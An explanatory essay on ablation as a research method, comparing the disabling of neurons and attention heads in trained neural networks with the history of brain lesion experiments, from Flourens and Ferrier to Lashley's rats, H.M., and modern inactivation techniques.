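# Ablation as an experimental method in neuroscience and in neural network interpretability

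## What an ablation experiment is

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes or disables part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Physiologists developed the method on animal brains in the nineteenth century. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and language models. In both fields, the experimenter measures a behaviour, disables a part, measures the behaviour again under the same conditions, and attributes the difference to that part.

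*ablation effect = performance of the ablated system − performance of the intact system*

A negative effect means that the system got worse. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, then two layers of 20 and 10 artificial neurons, then ten outputs, one for each digit. Intact, it classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. The team then disabled single neurons by setting all the connections that feed them to zero. Disabling neuron 12 of the first layer lowered accuracy to 50.1%, an ablation effect of 50.1 − 94.6 = −44.5 percentage points. Disabling neuron 6 had an effect of only −1.4 points.

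The measured effect of removing a neuron depends on the task used to test it. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 points on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 points on the other four. A test using only 0, 2, 3 and 5 would have made neuron 12 look minor. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points. This is why Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, describe a component's importance on a particular task rather than in general.

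### What follows from the difference

If disabling the part changes the behaviour, then the behaviour depended on the part, in this system, on these inputs, and with this way of disabling it. Even with these limits, that is a causal claim. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. They call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, biological or artificial.

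Observing a system without intervening gives weaker evidence. A researcher can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the input (whether a noun is plural, say) from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

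Ablation can test whether a system uses a part, but it reveals very little about what the part is used for. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of interpretability methods, represents an ablation study with a model of just three variables: the input, the output, and a two-valued switch that stands for the part under test. The output depends on the input and the switch. Nothing in the model specifies what the part computes, so a large ablation effect cannot confirm any particular account of that computation.

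Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, which is enough to show that the music depended on the cable. But the cable doesn't select the station, amplify the signal or contain the music. It supplies the current that every other part needs. The light on the dial also goes out, which suggests a general failure rather than one specific to the music. Researchers catch such cases with controls that build on this kind of comparison, including double dissociation.

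An ablation that has no effect also does not show that the part was idle. Suppose the radio switches to batteries when the mains supply fails. Cutting the cable then does not stop the music, even though the cable was carrying all the current a moment earlier.

A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour continues with that part alone. Disabling one part tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter disables everything else and checks whether the behaviour is still there. In the radio without batteries, the cable is necessary for the music but not sufficient, because a cable by itself plays nothing. In the radio with batteries, the cable is neither necessary nor sufficient.

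Ablation results are seldom all or nothing. The digit network without neuron 12 still scored 50.1%, where blind guessing among ten digits would score about 10%. The intact network scored 84.6 points above guessing, and the ablation removed 44.5 of those points, a little over half. Whether that makes neuron 12 "necessary" depends on what score counts as failure, and it is usually more informative to report the size of the drop.

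### The parts of a brain and of a language model

Neurons are cells that receive signals from other neurons and, when sufficiently excited, send brief electrical pulses down a long fibre, the axon. Anatomists divide the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas. In one of these, the primary motor cortex, different patches control different parts of the body, forming a distorted map of it. Bundles of axons run beneath the cortex and connect the areas. Ablation can damage an area or its connections, and often damages both. If the fibres from area A to area C pass under area B, a surgeon who removes B may also disconnect A from C, and the resulting deficit may be unrelated to what B's cells were doing.

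An artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a number called a weight, and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer.

Current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then processes these vectors with two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head can carry information from the position of "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately.

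Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite what they find. Each reads the vector at a position and adds its own output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and Millière and Buckner liken it to a memory with addresses, in which heads write to some regions and read from others. Setting aside some rescaling, the sum at the last position is

*final vector = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks*

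From this final vector the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Removing a head deletes one term from the sum. It also changes the input to every later component, which changes some of the other terms. The measured effect of an ablation includes both changes. The experimenter must also choose what to replace the head's output with, and zeros are only one option.

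Logits allow a finer measurement than counting right answers. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a logit 3 higher than "Berlin". Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so the model assigns Paris about twenty times the probability of Berlin (e³ ≈ 20). If ablating one head shrinks the gap to 1, Paris is only 2.7 times as likely, and the ablation effect is −2 in logits. If Paris is still the top answer, the effect on accuracy is zero, so reporting only accuracy would hide a substantial change.

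### Two meanings of "ablation study"

The word "ablation" came to computing from surgery and physiology, where it means cutting away tissue. Pierre Flourens made such operations a way of studying the brain in the 1820s. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the term in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, which were programs that combined several modules. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell reasoned that even the engineers of a deliberately designed system often do not know how much each part contributes, so they should remove one and run the program again. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also credits Newell with the name and traces it to similar studies in biology.

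Ablation requires a system that still works, though less well, when a part is removed. Many AI programs of the following decade stopped working altogether if they lost a part. An experimenter could instead replace a sophisticated part with a simpler one, such as a selective search strategy with an exhaustive search, and measure how much the original part had improved performance.

Millière and Buckner recount that researchers in the 1980s disabled units in neural networks at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. This property is called graceful degradation. In targeted ablation, the experimenter instead selects a part to test a hypothesis about its role, so showing that the network is robust overall is not enough.

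Removing a part from a system that learns can mean leaving it out before training or damaging it afterwards. This distinction doesn't arise for a program written by hand, which isn't trained. In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" tests a model's design in the first way. The developers of a new model leave out one element, train the reduced model, and compare it with the full one. Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, in *AutoAblation*, built software to run many such trials in parallel. The term is also used more loosely. Hütten and colleagues found it applied to experiments that only tune a model's settings, and they observe that researchers often run ablation studies to justify a design they have already chosen. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) had already noted that most published ablation studies of networks altered the structure or the implementation, whereas a neuroscientist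 would have damaged a finished brain.

The subject here is the second meaning, the neuroscientist's. The experimenter disables part of a trained network and tests the network without training it further. This shows whether that particular model, having learned as it did, relies on the part, whereas a design ablation shows whether a model could learn the task without the element.

Removing a part before training can give a very different result from damaging it afterward. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. Its encoder builds a representation of the image, and its decoder turns that representation into a list of objects. When DETR's developers removed all the encoder's blocks before training, the model lost only 3.9 points on a standard detection score. From this and similar results, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention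 would be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage. They then set a random half of the encoder's attention weights to zero in a trained DETR. Box placement fell by 39 points and classification by 29, the largest losses for any part they tested. The developers used a different score, so 39 and 3.9 are not directly comparable, but the encoder's attention still ranked opposite to the prediction. A plausible explanation is that a model trained without an encoder learns to manage without one, whereas a model trained with an encoder comes to depend on it.

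Pruning uses the same operation for a different purpose. Engineers delete weights to make a network smaller and faster, so they look for parts that they can remove with little effect on its performance. Neuron 6 of the digit network would be a good candidate.

In a related technique called patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes ablation (or "knockout") as a way to measure how much a component matters, and patching as a way to trace the causal relations between components. The two techniques overlap, since some forms of ablation also replace the removed values with values from another run.

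### Brains and networks as subjects of experiment

A trained network is a file of numbers, so experimenters can damage a copy and later restore every weight exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They can also run the damaged and the intact network on every input, as Meyes and colleagues did with their 10,000 digits. Hütten and colleagues repeated each level of damage with 100 different random selections of weights, always starting from the same trained model. An equivalent experiment on animals would need 100 animals for each level of damage, and their brains would differ even before the damage.

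A lesion is permanent. Cooling or a drug can silence tissue temporarily, but the animal may remember the first test when it is tested again. Animals also tire, which limits the number of trials. Most importantly, the brain changes after damage. Swelling goes down, surviving tissue reorganises, and the animal learns to work around its deficit, so the measured effect depends partly on when the animal is tested.

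A network's weights stay fixed during an ordinary ablation test, so it cannot relearn what it lost before the experimenter measures the damage. Later components may still offset part of the loss within the same computation, but relearning requires further training. Meyes and colleagues disabled parts of VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 19 layers, and retrained it. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round of training, even when they had disabled up to 80% of the filters (the pattern detectors) in one layer.

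In one respect, ablation results generalise more easily between brains than between neural networks, because the brains of a species share a layout. The primary visual cortex lies at the back of the brain in every cat, so an experimenter who lesions one cat knows where to look in the next. The neurons within a network layer are interchangeable before training. If Meyes and colleagues had trained a second digit network from a different random start, another neuron, or several together, might have taken the role of neuron 12. Experimenters can measure one network as exactly as they need by using copies of it, but the copies don't show whether the result holds for other networks.

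## How ablation became a method for studying the brain

Experimenters were damaging animal brains long before Pierre Flourens, the French physiologist who usually gets credit for the method. Joseph Du Verney made brain lesions in pigeons in 1673, and Luigi Rolando was removing brain tissue by 1809. Thomas (2015) cites this earlier work in *Priority Disputes in the History of Psychology* to dispute older textbooks that called Flourens the "father" of ablation.

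François Pourfour du Petit, an eighteenth-century French surgeon, had used lesions to study the cause of one-sided paralysis. Doctors of the time blamed it on fluid moving between the brain's cavities. Petit opened the skull of an officer who had been stabbed below the right eye with a rapier, lost all movement on the left side of his body, and died. He found nothing wrong with the cavities, but he did find an abscess at the front of the right hemisphere. He then drilled into the skulls of dogs, destroyed part of the brain, noted which movements failed, and dissected the brain afterwards. The paralysis was always on the side opposite the damage because, as the dissections showed, the fibres that carry commands for movement cross over on their way down to the spinal cord. According to Tizard's *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* (1959), physiologists had forgotten these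 experiments by Flourens's time.

### Flourens and the undivided hemispheres

Flourens worked more systematically than his predecessors. He repeated each operation on several animals and compared their behaviour before and after. He nursed them back to health before drawing conclusions, so that he would not mistake the shock of surgery for the loss of a function. His results, published in 1824, had far more influence than any earlier work, which is the better reason for calling him the founder.

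His target was the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who had assigned each mental faculty to its own place in the brain. Gall assigned sexual desire to the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain below the hemispheres. Flourens cut away a young dog's cerebellum layer by layer. The dog began to stagger in zigzags, fell backwards when it tried to advance, and turned left when it wanted to go right. Flourens wrote that the animal kept "all his intellectual faculties, all his senses" (translation reprinted in W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*). He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement, which physiologists still accept. He also placed the functions that keep an animal alive in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and perception, memory and will in the cerebral hemispheres.

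Flourens was wrong about how the hemispheres work. When he removed them from a pigeon in successive layers, its sight weakened with each cut, and it lost its hearing at the same moment it went completely blind. Another pigeon, kept alive by force-feeding after he removed its whole cortex, started moving only when something disturbed it. Flourens inferred that the hemispheres act as a single organ, with no parts specialised for different functions. He also claimed that if an animal recovered one faculty after a partial removal, it recovered all of them.

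Gall immediately objected that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once". If one region serves sight and another serves hearing, a slice across the top of both removes some of each, so the two senses fade together even though they depend on different tissue. Flourens probably also damaged more tissue than he knew. In one experiment he removed one of a frog's cerebral hemispheres, leaving it blind in one eye, and put an obstacle on the blind side. The frog hit the obstacle, then learned to avoid it. After he removed the other hemisphere, it threw itself against the same obstacle twenty times. Tizard points out that a frog operated on under sterile conditions is hardly impaired by losing its hemispheres, so infection, swelling or stray cuts must have damaged much else in Flourens's frog.

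His doctrine nevertheless held for about forty years. It suited a widespread belief that the mind is indivisible, and Tizard argues that this belief led physiologists to disregard contrary evidence, including Petit's.

### Broca's patients and the search for centres

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca challenged the view that the brain's hemispheres act as a single organ. He examined the brain of a hospital patient who had lost his speech but, by Broca's account, nothing else, and found damage at the base of the third frontal fold of the left hemisphere. Broca declared this area the centre for speech and concluded that the hemispheres contain many organs.

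Broca's first two cases did not fully support his conclusion. Half a century later, the neurologist Pierre Marie pointed out that one of the patients also had damage in a region further back that matters for language, and that the other had wasting throughout the brain. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* recounts that Broca's famous patient, known as "Tan", had suffered from epilepsy since youth and had been getting worse for 11 years before he died. Lesions caused by illness have no clear borders, so later researchers used statistics to compare many patients.

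Physiologists preferred to choose which part of the brain to damage. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak electric currents to the front part of a dog's cortex and found that different points moved different parts of the body. Removing those points on one side of the brain disturbed voluntary movement on the opposite side of the body. The British neurologist David Ferrier extended the work to monkeys, and for thirty years laboratories competed to find centres for every sense and movement.

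Many of their maps were wrong. Ferrier placed vision in the angular gyrus, a fold toward the side of the brain, but the main visual area is in the occipital lobes at the back. According to Tizard, Ferrier unwittingly cut the optic radiation, the fibres that carry visual signals to the occipital lobes, when he destroyed the angular gyrus, and he left part of the occipital lobes in place when he tried to remove them.

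### Ferrier's monkeys and Goltz's dogs

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz rejected the whole search for centres. He and Ferrier met in August 1881 at the International Medical Congress in London, and each brought live animals. Tyler and Malessa (2000), in *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*, put the audience at 3,000 of the world's leading medical figures.

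Goltz's dog had supposedly lost most of both hemispheres, including every area that Ferrier considered motor or sensory, but it walked about with only some clumsiness. One of Ferrier's monkeys had lost only the motor area of its left hemisphere seven months earlier. The right side of its face had recovered within two weeks, but it had never regained the use of its right arm. When the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot saw this monkey, he reportedly exclaimed "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). A second monkey, operated on in a different part of the brain, ignored percussion caps fired close to its head.

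Ferrier and his colleague Gerald Yeo burned out small areas with an electrically heated instrument and used antiseptics to keep infection from spreading the damage. Goltz at first drilled through the skull and washed brain tissue out with a jet of water, but from 1879 he cut away large blocks instead. Gamboa's *Goltz against cerebral localization* (2020) shows that he had an argument for operating this way, though historians have often put it down to poor technique. If an animal still sees after losing an area, that area cannot be the only one that supports sight, whereas blindness after the loss may be a passing side effect elsewhere in the brain. Goltz himself had mistaken a temporary effect for a permanent one in 1876, when he reported that dogs with damage to both hemispheres permanently lost the ability to hold things with their front paws. By 1879 he had seen the ability return.

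He even defended the imprecision of the water jet, arguing that it could not destroy the same tissue twice, so different dogs should have lost different functions if the brain contained separate centres. He operated in the same way on 51 dogs and saw much the same symptoms in all of them. This argument is weaker than it looks because holes that large could have overlapped heavily, he judged the symptoms by eye, and in those years he performed no autopsies to find out what each dog had lost.

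After the demonstration, Ferrier and Goltz agreed to have the dog and the paralysed monkey killed, and a committee examined the brains. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals* (1882) reported that, on first impression, Ferrier's lesion lay exactly where he had predicted, whereas Goltz had left considerable amounts of cortex in place, including parts of the motor centres Ferrier had identified. In *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* (1883), Langley complained that hastily printed woodcuts in the preliminary account of the examination showed a thick mass of connective tissue as healthy cortex, so readers would have underestimated the damage.

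Most of the profession sided with Ferrier. But spared cortex cannot fully explain what Goltz's dog could still do, because in 1892 Goltz described dogs from which he had removed the entire cerebrum. One lived for 18 months, and Goltz reported that such dogs still showed the functions attributed to the centres he had removed.

The results depended heavily on species, as Ferrier himself had warned at the congress. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reviews what physiologists have learned since. In humans, damage to the motor cortex often leaves lasting weakness or paralysis. Monkeys regain most movements but not the fine control of single fingers. Rats, cats and dogs can walk and run without any cortex. Anatomy partly explains these differences. In monkeys and humans, some fibres from the cortex connect directly to the nerve cells that drive the muscles,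 while in cats and rats they mostly end on intermediate cells. Ferrier had overreached as well. Charles Sherrington and his colleagues later removed the arm area from apes and monkeys, and the animals recovered enough to climb and to peel bananas.

Goltz and Ferrier also tested their animals differently. Goltz removed both occipital lobes from a dog and laid sheets of white paper on the floor. The dog stepped around the paper, which his healthy dogs trampled, and it refused to move when he blindfolded it. He concluded that it could see but no longer recognised what it saw. Whether the operation appeared harmless or devastating therefore depended on whether the test measured sight or recognition. Modern experiments have the same problem. Lopes and colleagues found that rats with motor-cortex lesions performed normally on many measures in an obstacle course, but did badly when the obstacles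 unexpectedly collapsed.

### Franz adds training

Goltz told the congress that his dog behaved like a demented animal. Onlookers thought it was rather intelligent, and neither side had a way to measure how impaired it was.

In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz combined animal training with ablation. He taught cats to escape from a puzzle box, removed part of the cortex, and then put them back in the box. Otto Kalischer in Berlin claimed in 1907 to have invented the same method, but Thomas concludes that Franz was first. With this method, researchers could test a specific habit and count trials instead of relying on a general impression of the animal.

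In a 1907 study, Franz removed both frontal lobes from ten monkeys and cats. The animals lost a recently learned method of escape, then relearned it in about as many trials as they had first needed. The operation had apparently removed the habit but not the ability to learn it. To rule out a general effect of surgery, Franz cut only the membrane around the brain in some animals, removed one frontal lobe in others, and removed different parts of the cortex in a third group. He concluded from the relearning that the remaining cortex could take over the work of the missing part, and he came to distrust precise localisation of function.

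### Lashley's rats

Franz taught the surgery to Karl Lashley, a younger American psychologist who wanted to find where the brain stores a learned habit. Lashley's *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) compared how rats with lesions of six sizes performed on mazes of three levels of difficulty.

Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes Lashley's procedure for the best-known of these, Maze III. A rat ran five trials a day until it completed ten in a row without error. It rested for ten days and then relearned the maze to the same standard, which showed how much a healthy rat forgets. Lashley operated immediately afterward, waited another ten days, and retrained the rat until it again made ten perfect runs in a row or reached 150 trials. After the rat died, he examined its brain to estimate how much cortex he had destroyed. The lesions covered from 4.5% to more than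 30% of the cortex.

Rats with larger lesions made more errors on every maze, and the increase was steepest on the hardest one. No rat that had lost less than 10% of its cortex showed a significant loss of the maze habit, and serious difficulty was rare below 15%. In 1933 the psychologist Louis Thurstone reanalysed the Maze III figures for learning after the operation and found that the rate of learning varied with the sixth power of the remaining cortex. If this relationship held exactly, a rat with 90% of its cortex would learn at 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 of the normal rate, and a rat with 70% at 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

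The location of the damage seemed to make no difference. Lashley drew two principles from this:

- *Equipotentiality*: any intact part of the cortex can carry out the function that another part has lost.
- *Mass action*: performance declines in proportion to the amount of cortex destroyed, wherever it lies.

Lashley's principles resemble those of Flourens, but he applied them only to complex abilities such as maze learning. He knew that some functions depend on a particular brain region. For example, a rat's ability to tell a bright panel from a dim one suffered only when he damaged the visual cortex.

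Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov thought that a strictly localised brain could produce the same results. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell, hearing and the feel of its own movements. Suppose that it uses four of these senses, and that each depends on its own patch of cortex, which covers 10% of the total and does a job no other patch can do. If losing any one sense adds 20 errors, then destroying any one patch has the same effect, which looks like equipotentiality. A lesion twice as large destroys two patches and adds 40 errors, which looks like mass action. In a maze so easy that one sense is enough, the rat could lose three patches and make no extra errors, so the effect of a lesion also depends on the maze's difficulty.

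Lashley tried to exclude this explanation by depriving rats of their senses. Lashley and Ball (1929) trained rats in a maze with eight blind alleys. The maze recorded errors automatically, so it could be run in total darkness, and its recording platforms were arranged to give no directional cue by touch. According to Tizard, Lashley found that neither blinding rats nor cutting the spinal pathways thought to carry the sense of movement affected their learning. But other experimenters found that the same spinal cuts barely disturbed tasks that depend on that sense, perhaps because the signals took another route, in which case Lashley had not removed it.

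Some direct tests contradicted him. Pickett (1952) trained blind rats in a maze they had to learn by the feel of their movements. The rats lost part of the habit after damage toward the front of the cortex but little of it after damage to the visual area, as Hunter would have predicted.

Thomas reanalyzed Lashley's data, sorting the rats by lesion site as well as size. Among those with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9%, five had damage across the parietal and occipital regions, in the rear half of the cortex, and they made significantly more errors after surgery than before. Four others, with lesions of similar size but little or no damage in those regions, showed no significant change. Location therefore seemed to matter, but the groups were very small and Thomas formed them after the fact. With only four rats, a real deficit could easily go undetected. Size also mattered, since five rats with lesions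 of under 5% in the same rear region showed no deficit.

Late in life Lashley joked that, on the evidence about where memory is stored, "the necessary conclusion is that learning just is not possible".

### H.M.

An operation to treat epilepsy changed the question researchers asked about memory. In the early 1950s the American surgeon William Scoville was removing tissue from the inner surface of the temporal lobes, mostly in patients with severe schizophrenia. In September 1953 he performed the operation on a young man known in the literature as H.M., whose epilepsy no drug could control. Scoville removed tissue as far as 8 cm back from the tips of both temporal lobes. This included the amygdala, a structure near the tip, and probably the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure behind the amygdala, along with the cortex next to the hippocampus.

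After the operation, H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, but he stopped retaining new experiences. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or even remember eating. Ten months after his family moved, he still had not learned the new address. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation.

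H.M.'s early memories still seemed vivid and normal, and his family saw no change in his personality. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before surgery, and Milner found no deficit in perception or reasoning. Patients with this severe form of amnesia could hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nothing distracted them. H.M. had lost a specific part of memory while his general intelligence stayed intact, whereas Lashley's experiments on rats had suggested that a complex ability declines gradually with the total amount of cortex lost.

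Scoville and Milner compared him with nine other surgical patients. Seven of the ten completed both an intelligence test and a memory test, each scaled so that 100 is average.

| Patient | Extent of removal | IQ | Memory quotient | Everyday memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm, both sides | 112 | 67 | severe |
| M.B. | 8 cm, both sides | 78 | 60 | severe |
| D.C. | 5.5 cm, both sides | 122 | 70 | severe |
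| M.R. | 5 cm, both sides | 123 | 81 | moderate |
| A.Z. | 5 cm, both sides | 96 | 84 | moderate |
| I.S. | 4 cm, both sides | 122 | 125 | none |
| E.G. | 9 cm, right side only | 93 | 90 | none lasting |

I.S. had lost the amygdala but kept the hippocampus, and her memory was excellent. E.G. had the longest removal, but only on one side. Her memory recovered within months, which suggests that one intact hippocampus is enough. Among the patients with damage to both hippocampi, larger removals generally went with worse memory. D.C. was an exception, with memory loss as severe as H.M.'s after a much smaller operation.

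Scoville and Milner were careful about what the series could establish. Nobody had yet examined the brains after death, so they knew only what the surgeon had intended to remove. I.S.'s case showed that losing the amygdala alone does not cause amnesia, but every patient who had lost part of the hippocampus on both sides had also lost the amygdala, so the series could not show what losing the hippocampus alone does. In an introduction to a 2000 reprint of their paper, Thomas Neylan notes that patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus also struggle to form new memories, though less severely than H.M. Later brain scans showed that H.M.'s surgery had also removed most of the entorhinal cortex, through which much of the hippocampus's input passes, so losing the hippocampus probably caused only part of his amnesia.

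## Ways to disable brain tissue, and why their results differ

H.M. lost several structures in one operation, so researchers turned to monkeys to find out which of them memory depends on. The American neuroscientist Mortimer Mishkin trained monkeys to recognise objects, then removed the amygdala, the hippocampus, or both. Removing one caused a mild deficit and removing both caused a marked one, so recognition memory seemed to depend on the pair. But Mishkin removed the tissue by suction, which unavoidably damaged the cortex next to it. In later experiments described in *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), damage to that cortex alone caused a similar deficit. A toxin that killed the cells of the amygdala and hippocampus but left the cortex intact caused no deficit.

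### Seven techniques

The table follows Bell and Bultitude's primer and *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022), a review of experiments on the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Fibres of passage are axons that run through an area without beginning or ending there.

| Technique | How it silences tissue | Time before testing | Duration | Completeness | Spares fibres of passage? |
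|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | suction removes the tissue | usually days to weeks | permanent | high | no |
| Excitotoxic lesion | a toxin overexcites neurons until they die | usually days to weeks | permanent | high where the toxin spreads | yes |
| Cooling | cold stops neurons firing | several minutes | up to hours | moderate | no |
| Muscimol | a drug inhibits neurons | 10–20 minutes | a few hours | moderate | yes |
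| Chemogenetics | a drug acts on receptors added to neurons | minutes | minutes to hours | low to moderate | yes |
| Optogenetics | light acts on proteins added to neurons | milliseconds | milliseconds to hours | low to moderate | yes |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | magnetic pulses induce currents | milliseconds | milliseconds to many minutes | uncertain | no |

Aspiration is the only common way to remove a large area of cortex almost entirely, and the surgeon can see what has been removed. But grey matter, which holds the cell bodies, looks much like the white matter beneath it, which consists of axons, so removing the whole target will probably cut some axons too. Excitotoxins such as ibotenic acid act on receptors near the cell body, so axons that pass through the area survive. Surgeons can also inject excitotoxins into deep structures through a fine needle, though it is hard to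 tell how far the toxin has spread.

To cool the cortex, experimenters rest a loop of tubing on it and pump cold fluid through the tubing. Firing returns to normal within about an hour of rewarming, but chilled blood can cool areas outside the target. The drug muscimol mimics GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. It wears off in a few hours, though traces of its effect can last a day. Cold and drugs both work less well in the deeper layers of the cortex.

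In the two genetic methods, neurons make a foreign protein, usually because the experimenter has injected a virus carrying the gene. Only neurons that make the protein respond, and only if enough of the drug or light reaches them. Optogenetic silencing can suppress excitatory neurons directly or activate the inhibitory neurons that suppress them. Both approaches can have unexpected results because cortical neurons are densely connected. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues review, researchers suppressed inhibitory neurons in one layer of the cortex, and inhibitory neurons in downstream layers became more active.

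Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery, so researchers can use it on people, but it reaches only cortex close to the skull. Some settings suppress activity and others increase it. Bell and Bultitude give an example from the frontal eye field, an area that helps control gaze. Patients with permanent damage there had trouble suppressing unwanted eye movements, while volunteers who received TMS over the same area became better at suppressing them.

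With any of these methods, silencing tissue beyond the target exaggerates the target's importance. Silencing too little of the target can understate its importance, because the remaining tissue may be enough to support the behaviour.

### Cut fibres and the orbitofrontal cortex

For years, researchers thought the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, linked objects to rewards. The evidence came from reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two objects hides food, then has to adjust when the experimenter switches the food to the other object. Monkeys did badly at this after surgeons aspirated the area. They also reacted abnormally to frightening things. Patients with damage to the same region had similar problems with reversal learning and with regulating emotion.

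Rudebeck and colleagues, whose work Bell and Bultitude recount, compared monkeys with aspiration lesions of this area to monkeys with excitotoxic lesions. The excitotoxic group learned reversals normally and showed normal fear, although they too had lost the area's cells. The team then aspirated only a small part of the area, chosen to cut the fibres running through it, and this produced both deficits. The deficits therefore came from disconnecting other parts of the brain. The agreement with human patients had been weak support for the original theory, since injuries and strokes damage fibres as well as cells.

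One deficit did result from losing the area's own cells, a loss both lesioned groups shared. A healthy monkey that has eaten its fill of one food will choose a different one, but neither group made this adjustment.

Sharma, Panlilio and colleagues (2026), in *Functional interrogation of neuronal connections by chemoptogenetic presynaptic ablation*, confined the damage further. They gave chosen neurons in zebrafish larvae a protein that binds a dye and, under near-infrared light, produces a toxic form of oxygen. Twenty minutes of light killed these neurons within a day, while neighbouring neurons without the protein survived. The team then attached the protein to synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals, and lit only one small region. The neurons with the protein lost their outputs there but kept their cell bodies.

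They used this to cut the connections from the fish's hearing and balance neurons to one of its two Mauthner cells, large neurons that trigger escape. The treated cell responded much less to sound than the other. Even damage this precise suddenly removes much of the downstream cell's input, which could also disturb functions that do not depend on the lost information.

### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

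In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and repeated it precisely. The team then destroyed the motor cortex. In the first test afterwards, 5 to 10 days later, the rats still performed their sequences. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work at Harvard, had assumed that learned skills originate in the motor cortex, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). But Ölveczky (2015) compares 15 intact rats with 11 that had no motor cortex, and concludes that rats do need the motor cortex to learn the skill.

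His laboratory then found that temporary inactivation gave a different result. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected muscimol into the forelimb area of the motor cortex in five rats that had mastered the task, only on the side that controls the preferred paw. They counted a trial as successful if the gap between presses was within 20% of the target (560 to 840 milliseconds). The rats performed normally on days when they received salt solution, but on muscimol days their movements became disorganised and their success rate fell sharply. Each muscimol test lasted only ten minutes, so that the rats had no time to learn to compensate.

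The injection almost certainly silenced less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. Earlier studies had found that comparable amounts of muscimol, dissolved in ten times as much fluid, affected roughly 4 to 14 cubic millimetres of brain, while the lesions had removed more than 23. One rat was still impaired at one twenty-fifth of the usual concentration. The team later destroyed this rat's motor cortex, and after ten days without practice the rat performed the skill as well as before. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), this lesion was improvised after Ölveczky accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection.

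Adding activity had a similar effect to removing it. In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues used light to excite neurons in the motor cortex just after the first press. The light produced no visible movement in a resting rat, but even 50 milliseconds of it disrupted the sequence.

### Zebra finches

In rats, nobody knew which circuits produced the skill, so the team could not look for the disturbance downstream. They turned to the zebra finch, whose song circuits are well mapped. The adult male sings one courtship song, a fixed series of syllables. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

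An excitotoxin destroyed all of Nif on both sides in five finches. When they began singing again two days later, their songs were close to the originals. Five others received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young birds. Birds that have lost HVC sound much the same. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact. An earlier study had inactivated Nif in adults without obvious effect, but Otchy and colleagues considered it inconclusive because the volumes injected were uncertain.

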